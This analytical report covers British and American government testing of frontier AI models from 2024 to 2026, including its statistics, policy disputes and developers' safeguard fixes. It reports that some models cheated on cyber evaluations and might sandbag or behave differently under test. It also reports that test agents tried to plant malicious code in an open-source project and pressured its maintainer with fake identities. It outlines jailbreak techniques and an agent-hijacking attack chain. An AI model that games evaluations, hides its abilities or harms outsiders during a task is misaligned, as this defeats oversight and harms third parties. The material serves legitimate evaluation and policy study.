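If these 14 tasks were a random sample of all apprentice-level tasks, an exact 95% confidence interval for the model's success rate would run from about 13% to 65%. That range includes both a model that would usually fail at such work and one that would usually succeed.

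A test this small can easily miss a real advance. A model that could solve half of all apprentice-level tasks would have about a one-in-five chance of solving five or fewer of these 14. To reduce the standard error to five percentage points, UK AISI would have needed about 92 tasks, and experts would have had to write or adapt each one and rate its difficulty.

In the second report, the same Claude model solved six of the 13 tasks at this level, or 46%. Its score was ten points higher than in the first report because it solved one more task and the set had one fewer.

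### The same model, tested twice

US AISI also ran the upgraded Sonnet on its own benchmarks in both exercises, first as the model under test and then as a reference model. The scores did not match:

| Benchmark | First report | Second report |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, solved at least once in ten attempts | 32.5% | 35.0% |
| Cybench, single attempt | 26.5% | 29.8% |
| MLAgentBench, average score | 57.3% | 48.6% |

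The change from 32.5% to 35% on Cybench is one challenge out of 40, which could be luck. US AISI had also modified its agent to cope with o1's faults. On one web challenge, all four older models did better the second time, with 34 successes in 40 attempts compared with 19 before. That change is too large to put down to luck, so something in the agent or the challenge had probably changed.

The Claude model may also have differed slightly between the two tests. US AISI tested a pre-release version in the first and the public version, through Amazon's Bedrock service, in the second.

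The drop on MLAgentBench, the set of machine-learning tasks, is more striking. The new Sonnet did worse on seven of the eight tasks for which US AISI published scores in both reports. The rules had changed in several ways:

| Rule | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per task | 5 | 10 |
| Messages per attempt | 60 | 100 |
| Time for running tools | 10 minutes per command, so up to 10 hours in total | 10 minutes per command and 120 minutes in total |
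| Earliest submission | After 20 messages | After 25 messages or 30 minutes of tool use |

Neither the extra attempts nor the higher message limit explains the drop in the new Sonnet's average. More attempts make an average more precise but do not systematically raise or lower it, and a higher message limit should raise it. The missing house-price task in the second set of results does not explain the drop either, since the first average would have been 57.8% without it.

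The 120-minute limit is a more likely cause. In the first test, the new Sonnet spent an average of 73 minutes per attempt running tools, and some attempts probably took much longer than two hours. Under the new rule, US AISI would have cut those short, and an agent that ran out of time without submitting anything scored zero. The models that had used the most time also lost the most points on the eight shared tasks:

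| Model | Average tool time, first test | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| June Sonnet | 89 minutes | 44% | 30% |
| New Sonnet | 73 minutes | 58% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 59 minutes | 31% | 24% |

Three models are too few to confirm this explanation, and the changes to the agent may have contributed. The GPT-4o figures are also inconsistent, since US AISI gave the model's first average as 22.5% but the nine task scores in the same table average 34%.

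o1 and the new Sonnet were level when tested under the same rules. Comparing the two reports directly could easily make o1 look much weaker, because it scored 48% in December and the new Sonnet scored 57% in November. US AISI avoided this mistake by running the reference models again.

### From a capability score to a risk estimate

Even a very precise score would not be an estimate of risk. For biological weapons, a simple way to think about the harm a model adds is:

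added harm = number of people who try × increase in their chance of success × harm if they succeed

US AISI's multiple-choice questions do not measure any of these three quantities. They measure, for example, whether a model can pick the right correction to a laboratory protocol. To benefit from that ability, a person would have to ask the right question, recognise a good answer and follow it using real materials. The model would also have to offer something the person could not get from a textbook or a web search.

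US AISI thought such questions were most useful when a model did badly, because a model that knows far less than trained experts is less likely to help much. Once a model matches the experts, testers need other methods, such as the laboratory uplift studies the institute recommended.

These studies measure the increase in the chance of success more directly, but they need many participants. Suppose 100 beginners attempt a harmless laboratory procedure, half of them with a model's help. Five of the 50 without the model succeed, and ten of the 50 with it. The success rate doubles from 10% to 20%, but the standard error of the difference is about seven percentage points (√(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 50 + 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 50)), so the ten-point gain could still be due to chance.

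UK AISI's unpublished biology findings probably also depend on inferring how well a model could advise on dangerous viruses from its answers about harmless ones. According to TIME, its testers agreed not to enter classified information into models running on the companies' computers, and the companies agreed not to keep logs of the tests. Irving said testers could ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, because a model that gives detailed advice on one can do the same for the other. This is plausible for general laboratory techniques, but such a test could miss difficulties specific to a dangerous pathogen.

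Later evidence is closer to what people can actually do. The UK government's December 2025 announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes AI systems as helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that was previously beyond them. That is more worrying than a high score on a written test, although ordinary laboratory work is still some way from making a weapon.

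### The critics' case and the replies

Before either joint test took place, the Ada Lovelace Institute made the fullest case against voluntary testing. It cited reports that three of the four major developers had not given UK AISI the pre-release access it had requested to their latest models. It also argued that testers who could only prompt a model, without seeing its training data, would struggle to find unexpected abilities.

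Dependence on the companies also affects what a government asks them for. According to TIME, British officials first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The companies refused, and the officials dropped the request, partly because they thought good relations with the companies mattered more. "We want to preserve our relationships with labs," Irving said, adding that this was hard to avoid in a purely voluntary system.

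The British government's best reply is that companies have cooperated. UK AISI had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, according to an answer by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, published on Parallel Parliament. That number does not show how deep the institute's access was or what it refrained from asking. But the two institutes depended on Anthropic's goodwill and still published their finding that known attacks defeated its model's safeguards.

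Another complaint is that the institutes did not decide beforehand which results would be alarming, so no model could fail. The Ada Lovelace Institute contrasted this with medicines, where companies can help develop the measures used in clinical trials but regulators decide whether a drug reaches the market. Anthropic does set thresholds in advance in its Responsible Scaling Policy, but it chooses them itself. In January 2025, UK AISI was drafting its own thresholds for severe risks, which TIME reported could trigger stricter regulation.

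The institutes had some reason to wait. The new Sonnet would have exceeded a 50% threshold on MLAgentBench in the first report and fallen below it in the second. A useful threshold has to specify the agent, the time limit and the number of attempts as well as the score. Governments would have to agree on these details to have a common standard. Raconteur's *Inside the UK’s AI Security Institute* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have objected to the differences between British and American tests.

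The most fundamental criticism is that the institutes could not delay a release. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued that testing is meaningful only if a regulator can keep a dangerous model off the market, and the Center for AI Policy made a similar point when it compared the Sonnet results with a product recall. Ilott and Leung of UK AISI saw a different purpose, writing that the tests give governments "an empirical basis to decide if, when, and how to intervene" (quoted in TIME).

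That is a sensible purpose, but achieving it depends on governments acting on what they learn. Britain had still not announced mandatory testing in August 2026, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

The Ada Lovelace Institute argued that current tests cannot establish whether a model is safe, but also that the government should be able to block unsafe models. A regulator that relied on tests like those of 2024 would have had little basis for blocking either model, since both were close to models already on the market. The institute also proposed gathering better evidence by testing products in the settings where people use them and compelling companies to hand over training data. This evidence would make a power to block releases easier to defend, but gathering it would take much longer than the US and UK government institutes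 had in 2024.

Critics can also object that the public saw the results only after release, although the developers had initial findings earlier. UK AISI says it often withholds results for reasons of security and intellectual property. These are good reasons to keep the details of an attack secret, but weaker reasons to delay publishing the basic finding that a model's safeguards fail.

Testers can publish earlier when a developer releases a model gradually. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that UK AISI published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026, six days after Anthropic announced the model and while the public still had no access to it.

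### Whether either test changed a release or a safeguard

There appears to be no public evidence that either test delayed a release or led a developer to change a safeguard. TIME concluded in January 2025 that UK AISI had "not yet proved" that it could use its tests to make AI systems safer. It also reported that the institute often did not disclose whether companies had acted on its findings. Developers could therefore have made fixes without public knowledge.

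The capability results gave Anthropic and OpenAI little reason to delay. The safeguard results gave Anthropic more reason to act, but the published scores cover only the version that the institutes tested, so they cannot show what the company did afterwards. They do allow a comparison with the June Sonnet on attacks that already existed:

| Attack | Attempts per request | June Sonnet complied | New Sonnet complied |
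|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's main attack | 1 | 99% | 78% |
| Second known attack | 1 | 25% | 36% |
| Third known attack | 20 | 53% | 19% |

The second of the three attacks worked more often on the newer version. If Anthropic had systematically closed known weaknesses between the two versions, all three attacks should have become less effective.

Anthropic introduced stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that its upcoming models were increasingly likely to reach a threshold in the company's own policy. That explanation gives no reason to credit the 2024 test for the change.

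There is better evidence from later tests that developers respond to specific findings. Xander Davies leads UK AISI's red team, which simulates attacks on models. He told The New York Times in 2026 that companies "try to fix it, report something back to us". His team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. This is Davies's own account, and he has an interest in presenting the work as useful.

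### What later tests have eased and made harder

By May 2026, UK AISI was using much harder tasks, including a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would usually take a skilled human 20 hours. Such tasks can distinguish between models that would all have scored close to 100% on the non-expert tasks of 2024.

The institute has also tried harder to find the upper limit of models' abilities. In 2026 tests, it gave agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters meant to catch hacking attempts. These changes make a test less likely to understate a model's abilities, but eWeek pointed out that they also make the results harder to apply to ordinary customers, who use the model with its filters on.

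Other limits have barely changed. UK AISI still receives no information about how companies train their leading models, according to The New York Times. The institute also keeps much of its research private.

More capable models have also made the scores harder to trust. In July 2026 UK AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. In 2024 the institutes scored agents by the flags they found, which works only if an agent has to hack the target to get the flag. If it can find the flag online or in the scoring software, its score will overstate its ability at the intended task, although getting the flag that way may also take some hacking skill.

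A model that recognises a test could cause the opposite error by deliberately doing badly. It could also refuse harmful requests during the test and answer them later, which would make its safeguards look stronger than they are. UK AISI is studying whether models recognise tests and change their behaviour. Running more tasks would not solve this problem, because the error bars would shrink around the wrong score if a model held back every time.

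Testers also have to protect people outside the test. Dunton (2026) reported in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that, during routine British tests, agents running Anthropic and OpenAI models had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The agents had also created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code.

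UK AISI responded by tightening internet access and adding monitoring that can stop an agent in real time, according to IT Brief UK. It is also reviewing its tests so that containment does not depend on how a model behaves. These precautions are necessary, but testing an agent with less internet access may again understate what a real attacker could do with it.

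## New names and joint work on safeguards in 2025

Eight weeks after the institutes published their report on o1, the British government renamed its institute, and the US Department of Commerce renamed the American one in June 2025. Critics took both new names as signs of a change in purpose. Still, that year the institutes tested the safeguards of Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems with much deeper access than they had described in 2024, and both companies made fixes based on the findings.

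### The British renaming

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the name "AI Security Institute" at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The institute would concentrate on AI risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* pointed out that in 2023 the government had wanted the institute to explore all risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI.

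Kyle gave an economic reason as well as a security one. He argued in a written statement that Britain could not build up its AI industry without reducing the risks (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name "better reflects" the institute's focus. He also insisted that its work "won't change", and Hogarth, still the institute's chair, said it had focused on security from the start.

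This was largely true of the joint tests. Neither 2024 report had measured bias. UK AISI had already consulted the Home Office about its harmful test requests, and the two would now run a new criminal misuse team together. Loss of control also stayed on the agenda. In his statement (Parallel Parliament, 2025), Kyle warned of risks "from the models themselves", and that spring UK AISI published a benchmark of AI systems' ability to replicate on their own. In September it published a study of whether chatbots misinform voters, so it had not dropped social questions entirely.

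The institute also partnered with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute interpreted this as a sign that the government was turning to the use of frontier AI in defence and national security, where AI Now saw significant risks. The government said the laboratory would help assess the risks of frontier AI. The announcement alone is weak evidence that the government planned to use the models for defence or national security.

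### The American renaming

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced on 3 June 2025 that US AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). His explanation was more political than Kyle's. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that national security had long been a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". This is a strange description of US AISI, which could not regulate anyone and had tested models only with their developers' consent.

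The two governments' announcements overlap most on the dangers to test for and least on the institutes' role abroad:

| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Risks stressed | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse | "Demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons; hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries' AI |
| Risks dropped | Bias and freedom of speech | None by name |
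| Role abroad | Protecting allies' citizens as well as Britain's | Guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology; securing US dominance of AI standards |
| Staffing | A new criminal misuse team; no headcount | No headcount |

CAISI stayed within NIST and kept its main testing functions. Under Lutnick's plan, it would still make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. The focus on "demonstrable" risks probably left less room for more speculative ones such as loss of control, which Lutnick's list of tasks omits.

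Outside commentators disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* includes a statement that describes the change as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Both views are defensible, because the tests for biological and cyber risks continued but the government gave them a different public purpose.

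CAISI's task of guarding against foreign regulation could strain the partnership, because Britain has its own rules for American technology companies. CAISI might have to oppose the regulations of a government with which it also had to cooperate on science.

Neither government announced staff cuts when it renamed its institute, and neither gave figures showing whether its number of testers had changed since 2024.

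### Anthropic's account

Anthropic and OpenAI each described their work with the two institutes on 12 September 2025. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) mainly covers its Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block attempts to misuse a model. It reports that each institute evaluated several versions of the classifiers on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment. Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 under its stricter AI Safety Level 3 Standard.

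In 2024 the institutes had a single testing window before each launch, so they could not check whether a fix worked. In 2025 Anthropic gave them early prototypes of the classifiers, used their findings to strengthen the system, and then gave them newer versions to attack. During critical phases, the company and the testers communicated daily.

The testers also had more access and information. Anthropic supplied models with protections ranging from none to the full set of safeguards, so a tester could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it step by step to stronger defences. Anthropic also shared the design of its safeguards, their known weaknesses and its detailed rules on prohibited content, which helped the testers focus their search.

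The testers could see the classifiers' scores as they worked. Suppose a classifier blocks any message that scores above 50 out of 100, and a tester changes an attack so that its score falls from 95 to 80. An outsider would see only that both messages were blocked and might abandon the idea. A tester who can see the scores knows that the change helped and can build on it.

This was close to what UK AISI had asked developers for in October 2024, although Anthropic did not mention fine-tuning or a promise not to log the testers' queries.

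Anthropic gave five examples of what the testers found:

| Finding, in general terms | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|
| False statements in the text could mislead the classifiers | Patched the weakness |
| A universal jailbreak concealed harmful exchanges from the usual detection methods | Restructured the safeguards |
| Testers could disguise requests with codes and altered characters | Improved detection |
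| Testers could break harmful text into harmless-looking pieces | Made targeted improvements to the filters |
| An automated system turned a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one | Was still using the result to improve the safeguards |

A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on many different harmful requests, so it is more useful to an attacker than a trick that works once. Anthropic redesigned the safeguards to address the type of weakness behind the jailbreak in the second row. If it had blocked only that jailbreak, attackers might have found a variant that still worked.

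This is much better evidence that government testing changed a product than anything public about the 2024 tests, but it is still the company's own account. Anthropic published no success rates from before and after the redesign, so outsiders cannot tell how much harder the system became to break. It also did not say which institute found which weakness, or which repairs it had finished before Opus 4 came out.

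Defences improved in 2025, but in February 2026 UK AISI published another automated technique, which it said could generate universal jailbreaks against the best defended systems.

### OpenAI's account

OpenAI gave the two institutes different problems. CAISI examined whether an attacker could take over ChatGPT Agent, and UK AISI examined whether users could get past the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.

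ChatGPT Agent can research a question in several steps, operate a remote web browser, run code and connect to services such as Google Drive, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card*. Someone who takes control of it could therefore reach the user's accounts. This made the user a possible victim, whereas the 2024 tests had treated the user as the possible attacker.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how CAISI used early access to learn how the system worked, and later attacked the released product. CAISI found two new security flaws, which at first seemed useless to an attacker because other protections blocked their use. It then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read.

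The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it would have let a sophisticated attacker control the computers that the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of the report.

If CAISI had judged each flaw separately, it might have recorded them as two harmless bugs. It needed specialists in both ordinary software security and AI to see that the flaws were dangerous together. CAISI did this red-teaming after the product was public, so early access does not seem to have exposed the full attack before launch. OpenAI did not disclose how long customers had been using the vulnerable version.

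#### The biological safeguards

UK AISI began its work in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. It attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and UK AISI tried again. The two teams met about once a week.

OpenAI provided helpful-only models, unreleased safeguards and its internal guidance on biological misuse. It also let UK AISI switch off individual defences and read the reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations for misuse, so testers could see why a monitor had let a harmful message through.

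UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, to others by correcting its policy enforcement, and to others by training its classifiers further. Testing the whole product was especially useful because UK AISI found configuration errors that let malicious material enter or leave without triggering moderation, which a test of the model alone could have missed.

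OpenAI also stopped its system from banning the testers' accounts. This let UK AISI find more weaknesses in the time available, but it makes the results harder to apply to a real attacker. Suppose an attacker needs 50 suspicious attempts to develop a jailbreak, and each carries an independent 5% risk of a ban. The chance of finishing on one account is 0.95^50, or about 8%. An attacker who can open new accounts could continue after a ban, so the effectiveness of bans also depends on whether OpenAI recognises returning users.

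OpenAI reported UK AISI's view that the full moderation system had become substantially stronger. Towards the end, universal attacks required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings during development. UK AISI published no measurements of the improvement. Its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirmed that both companies had given the institute in-depth access and referred readers to the companies' posts for the findings.

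### Whether the renamings weakened the partnership

The new names do not appear to have disrupted the work. UK AISI started testing OpenAI's biological safeguards three months after it was renamed, and CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent the month after Lutnick's announcement. The interest in safeguards also predated the new names, as UK AISI had published principles for evaluating safeguards ten days before Kyle spoke in Munich.

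Both institutes continued to describe themselves as partners. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits CAISI's evaluations with concrete improvements at both companies and describes the evaluations as "completed in partnership with the UK AI Security Institute". UK AISI praised the collaboration in similar terms.

The 2025 accounts are good evidence that both institutes kept working with the companies, but they show less clearly how closely the two staffs worked with each other. OpenAI described no test that the institutes ran together, and its phrase "joint red-teaming" for the biological work seems to refer to itself and UK AISI. Anthropic wrote that each institute evaluated the classifiers, but did not say whether they exchanged attacks. In 2024, by contrast, the institutes disclosed that UK AISI had given US AISI a jailbreak.

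The arrangement with OpenAI also looks like a division of labour, which the institutes had not used in their 2024 tests. It let them cover two very different dangers at once, but with only one set of results for each.

A more serious strain came in 2026, more than a year after the renamings. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the Trump administration asked American developers not to give UK AISI new models before release, then withdrew the request that October.

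### How results now reach the public

The institutes appear to have published no joint technical report on an unreleased model since the one on o1. UK AISI's list of its posts up to 26 October 2026 contains none, though it includes one later joint evaluation with CAISI, of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and UK AISI and CAISI published their findings a week later. This was before Moonshot's planned deadline for releasing the model's weights, which would let anyone download and run it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presents a single set of results under both institutes' names, rather than separate British and American sections as in 2024.

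The model scored 32% on ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks about exploiting weaknesses in the software behind the Chrome browser. It never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, while the most capable models reached it on 20 tasks on average. It completed the simulated 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards never stopped it from attempting these tasks.

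The assessment was a joint test of a publicly accessible model, the kind of exercise the two governments had promised in April 2024. It was narrower than the tests of Sonnet and o1, covering only cybersecurity and its safeguards, and it came after the model's release.

Each institute also publishes on its own. CAISI has issued public evaluations of several Chinese models, including *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a later evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, and a 21-page report on GLM-5.2. UK AISI has published findings on American models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and combined two years of results in its trends report. However, most public information about joint work on the safeguards of American models comes from the companies.

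The companies' posts answer different questions from the 2024 reports:

| What a reader might want to know | Joint reports of 2024 | Company posts of September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks and attempts | Yes | No |
| Success rates | Yes, often with margins of error | Only one, for the attack on ChatGPT Agent |
| Comparison with other developers' models | Yes | No |
| Which institute did what | Yes | Yes for OpenAI; mostly no for Anthropic |
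| Testers' access | Only in outline | In detail |
| What the company repaired | No | Yes |

Readers of the posts learn more about how testing affects a product but can check much less. Each company also chooses what to disclose, so it can emphasize the weaknesses it has fixed and leave out any it could not. Neither company listed unresolved problems, although Anthropic acknowledged that it was still working on the last of its five examples. The British government also had an interest in good relations with the companies, and it announced a partnership with Anthropic on AI's economic and public benefits on the same day as the institute's new name.

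System cards come out with the model, whereas the 2024 joint reports and the September posts came out after release. Their coverage of outside testing varies. In the card for Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic gave third-party assessments less than a page. OpenAI disclosed more for ChatGPT Agent, according to VentureBeat. Sixteen researchers with relevant doctorates made 110 attempts to break its safeguards, and 16 attempts exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. The researchers were from OpenAI's own network of testers, so the figures do not describe the governments' work.

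The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* presents the institute's testing as "visible proof" of Britain's commitment to responsible AI. The proof would be more convincing with measurements. For the upgraded Sonnet, the institutes published an attack's success rate without revealing how the attack worked. They could also publish success rates for attacks on each version of a classifier, which would show whether the repairs had helped.

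### The Technology Prosperity Deal

On 18 September 2025, six days after the companies' posts, the two governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, which covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. Its full text, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, names both institutes and gives them a "shared mission to promote secure AI innovation". The institutes were to work towards best practices in measurement and standards, improve their understanding of the most advanced models, and exchange staff.

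The Trump White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) says the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership, presenting it as both an endorsement and a change of direction. The deal's text was firmer about exchanging staff than the British summary of the April 2024 memorandum, in which the institutes intended only to explore exchanges. But it did not promise a joint test or mention sharing information about models. A week later, NIST repeated the deal's description of the institutes' work almost word for word but left out the staff exchanges.

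The deal created no legal obligations and committed neither government to spend money. It would take effect only alongside "substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, a wider trade agreement the two countries had reached that May.

The US suspended the deal in December, and officials confirmed this on the 15th, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025). Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said Britain first had to make "substantial progress" in trade talks, according to TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal*. Xinhua's *US suspends implementation of tech deal with Britain* (2025) listed American complaints about digital regulation, food standards and rules for industrial goods, but none about the institutes.

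Work on the deal tentatively restarted in February 2026, beginning with nuclear energy, according to a Financial Times report that Reuters could not immediately verify (CNA, *US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports*). The AI and quantum parts were stalled, according to a summary of the same report by RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency (*СМИ*, 2026). In October, *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) still described the revival as partial, with disputes over Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules unresolved.

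The institutes tested Kimi K3 together that July, so they evidently did not need the deal to cooperate. The deal also left existing agreements between the two governments unchanged, so the 2024 memorandum did not depend on it.

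## The 2026 dispute over British access to American models

In May 2026 three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. Microsoft also made an agreement with UK AISI. But in September Anthropic released a model without giving it to UK AISI, and Politico reported that the White House wanted American agencies to test new models first. The White House reportedly dropped this demand in October.

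### Who agreed to what in May

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published on 5 May, covers only the three companies' agreements with CAISI and does not mention UK AISI. In August 2024, however, NIST had announced that the American institute would work with its British partner on feedback to Anthropic and OpenAI.

IT Pro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that all three companies agreed to submit models to both institutes, but it describes a British agreement only for Microsoft. The article may have merged the American announcement about three companies with Microsoft's announcement about two institutes.

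| Company | Agreement with CAISI | Agreement with UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | New in May 2026 | New in May 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | New in May 2026 | Reported by IT Pro, without details |
| xAI | New in May 2026 | Reported by IT Pro, without details |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Signed in 2024, since renegotiated | Voluntary access on unpublished terms |

Google DeepMind was probably already cooperating with UK AISI, since in January a member of parliament had treated the institute's early access to Gemini 3 as a known fact. There is less reason to assume that xAI was cooperating.

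Under its agreement with CAISI in the US, Microsoft would help improve methods for finding unexpected behaviour and ways to misuse a model, including shared datasets and workflows. Its agreement with UK AISI covers research on how to evaluate dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them. It also covers how chatbots interact with users in sensitive situations, which is a more social question than the "demonstrable risks" CAISI concentrates on.

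NIST disclosed more than it had in 2024 about how much access the US government has to models. It said that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, and that specialists from across the government may take part in the tests. It also said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

The agreements also support testing in classified environments, where American specialists could use secret knowledge that they could not safely type into a company's ordinary systems. The results could be harder to share with Britain, however, because the 2024 memorandum allows the institutes to share information only as national law permits.

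CAISI had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. NIST's announcement does not include the new terms, so it is unclear whether they restrict what the companies may show foreign testers.

### The American restrictions of June

UK AISI had early access to Anthropic's most capable models that spring. On 15 April the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026) cited the institute's finding that Anthropic's new model Mythos was substantially more capable at cyber offence than earlier models. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been "one of only a handful of organisations" with access to both Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, before their release, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security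 Implications* (2026).

By the time the minister spoke, the US government had imposed temporary export restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that essentially barred foreign users from both, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. In the Lords debate, a peer said Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to act.

American customers seem to have lost access as well. South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Washington let Anthropic supply the software to some "trusted" American firms two weeks after blocking it over safety. It is unclear whether UK AISI could keep using the models in the meantime. The minister's statement covers only the period before release.

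### Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. The model has relaxed safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to approved partners in Project Glasswing, a programme it set up after launching the first Mythos. UK AISI therefore could not test the model as an ordinary customer after release, as it can with most commercial models.

The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model to UK AISI but had given access to similar American organisations. IT Pro, relaying the report, described this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Outsiders cannot fully check that claim because the British government does not routinely disclose which models the institute receives.

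The best evidence that UK AISI did not have Mythos 5.1 is a letter that its director, Henry de Zoete, sent to a parliamentary committee that September, acknowledging this. According to The Indian Express, UK AISI also wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access to the model. De Zoete knew first-hand what his own institute had received, but he had to rely on Anthropic to know whether other foreign organisations had access.

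De Zoete apparently wrote to the Commons Business and Trade Committee, which had its own complaint about access to the institute. Its chair, Byrne, wrote to him on 7 September (*Business and Trade Committee meeting*, 2026) that the committee had asked in July to meet the institute and had waited almost two months for a reply. The institute had then proposed a date when members would be away. The committee wanted the meeting for an inquiry into AI, business and the workforce, so its request had not started with the question of Mythos 5.1.

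At about the time UK AISI lacked access to Anthropic's leading model, it tested GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release. The British government called Astra OpenAI's most powerful model. De Zoete confirmed the test in his letter, and a Cabinet Office spokesperson told IT Pro that it had taken place the previous week.

De Zoete used the Astra test to argue that the loss was limited. Mint quotes his view that the institute could still test models that "represent industry-wide capability jumps". His argument is reasonable if the leading developers' models are similar in capability, because testing one company's best model then gives a fair idea of what the others can do.

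The argument is weaker for safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI each build their own defences, so testing Astra's filters could not reveal a weakness in those on Mythos 5.1. The argument also fails if the missing model is well ahead in a dangerous skill such as hacking, which the institute cannot rule out without testing that model.

### The reported White House request

British officials initially saw Anthropic's decision as part of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, according to the Financial Times. Politico gave a different explanation on 24 September, reporting that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them.

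According to the Greek news site enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, Politico had two unnamed sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. The official defended and explained the request, which makes the report more credible than an anonymous complaint from a rival or a critic. The White House and OpenAI did not immediately respond, and Anthropic declined to comment.

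When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, it had already said that it was coordinating with the US government to give more American and international partners access as soon as possible. This shows that the government had some role in deciding who could use the model from the day of its release, but not that the government had told Anthropic to exclude UK AISI specifically.

Some reports made a stronger claim than Politico did. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) opens with the claim that UK AISI "won't be granted access" to the companies' new models. Politico described a request to wait for the American tests, so UK AISI could still receive a model before release if those tests finished early enough.

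It is also uncertain which models the request covered. Kelly connects it with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. If Kelly is right, UK AISI may have lost its pre-launch access to these models, but it could use the public versions afterwards. Mythos 5.1 was a more serious loss because there was no public version.

The administration official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If that is true, American agencies must have tested Astra before the British did, or agreed to let the British start. The same applies to the first Mythos and Fable. Otherwise the policy was newer, or less consistent, than the official suggested.

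### Security and the order of testing

The American case for getting access first is strongest for models that can hack. If a new model can find unknown weaknesses in the software that runs a power grid, each additional person who can use it might find them too before anyone repairs them. The senior official said the White House wanted to review new models and secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners.

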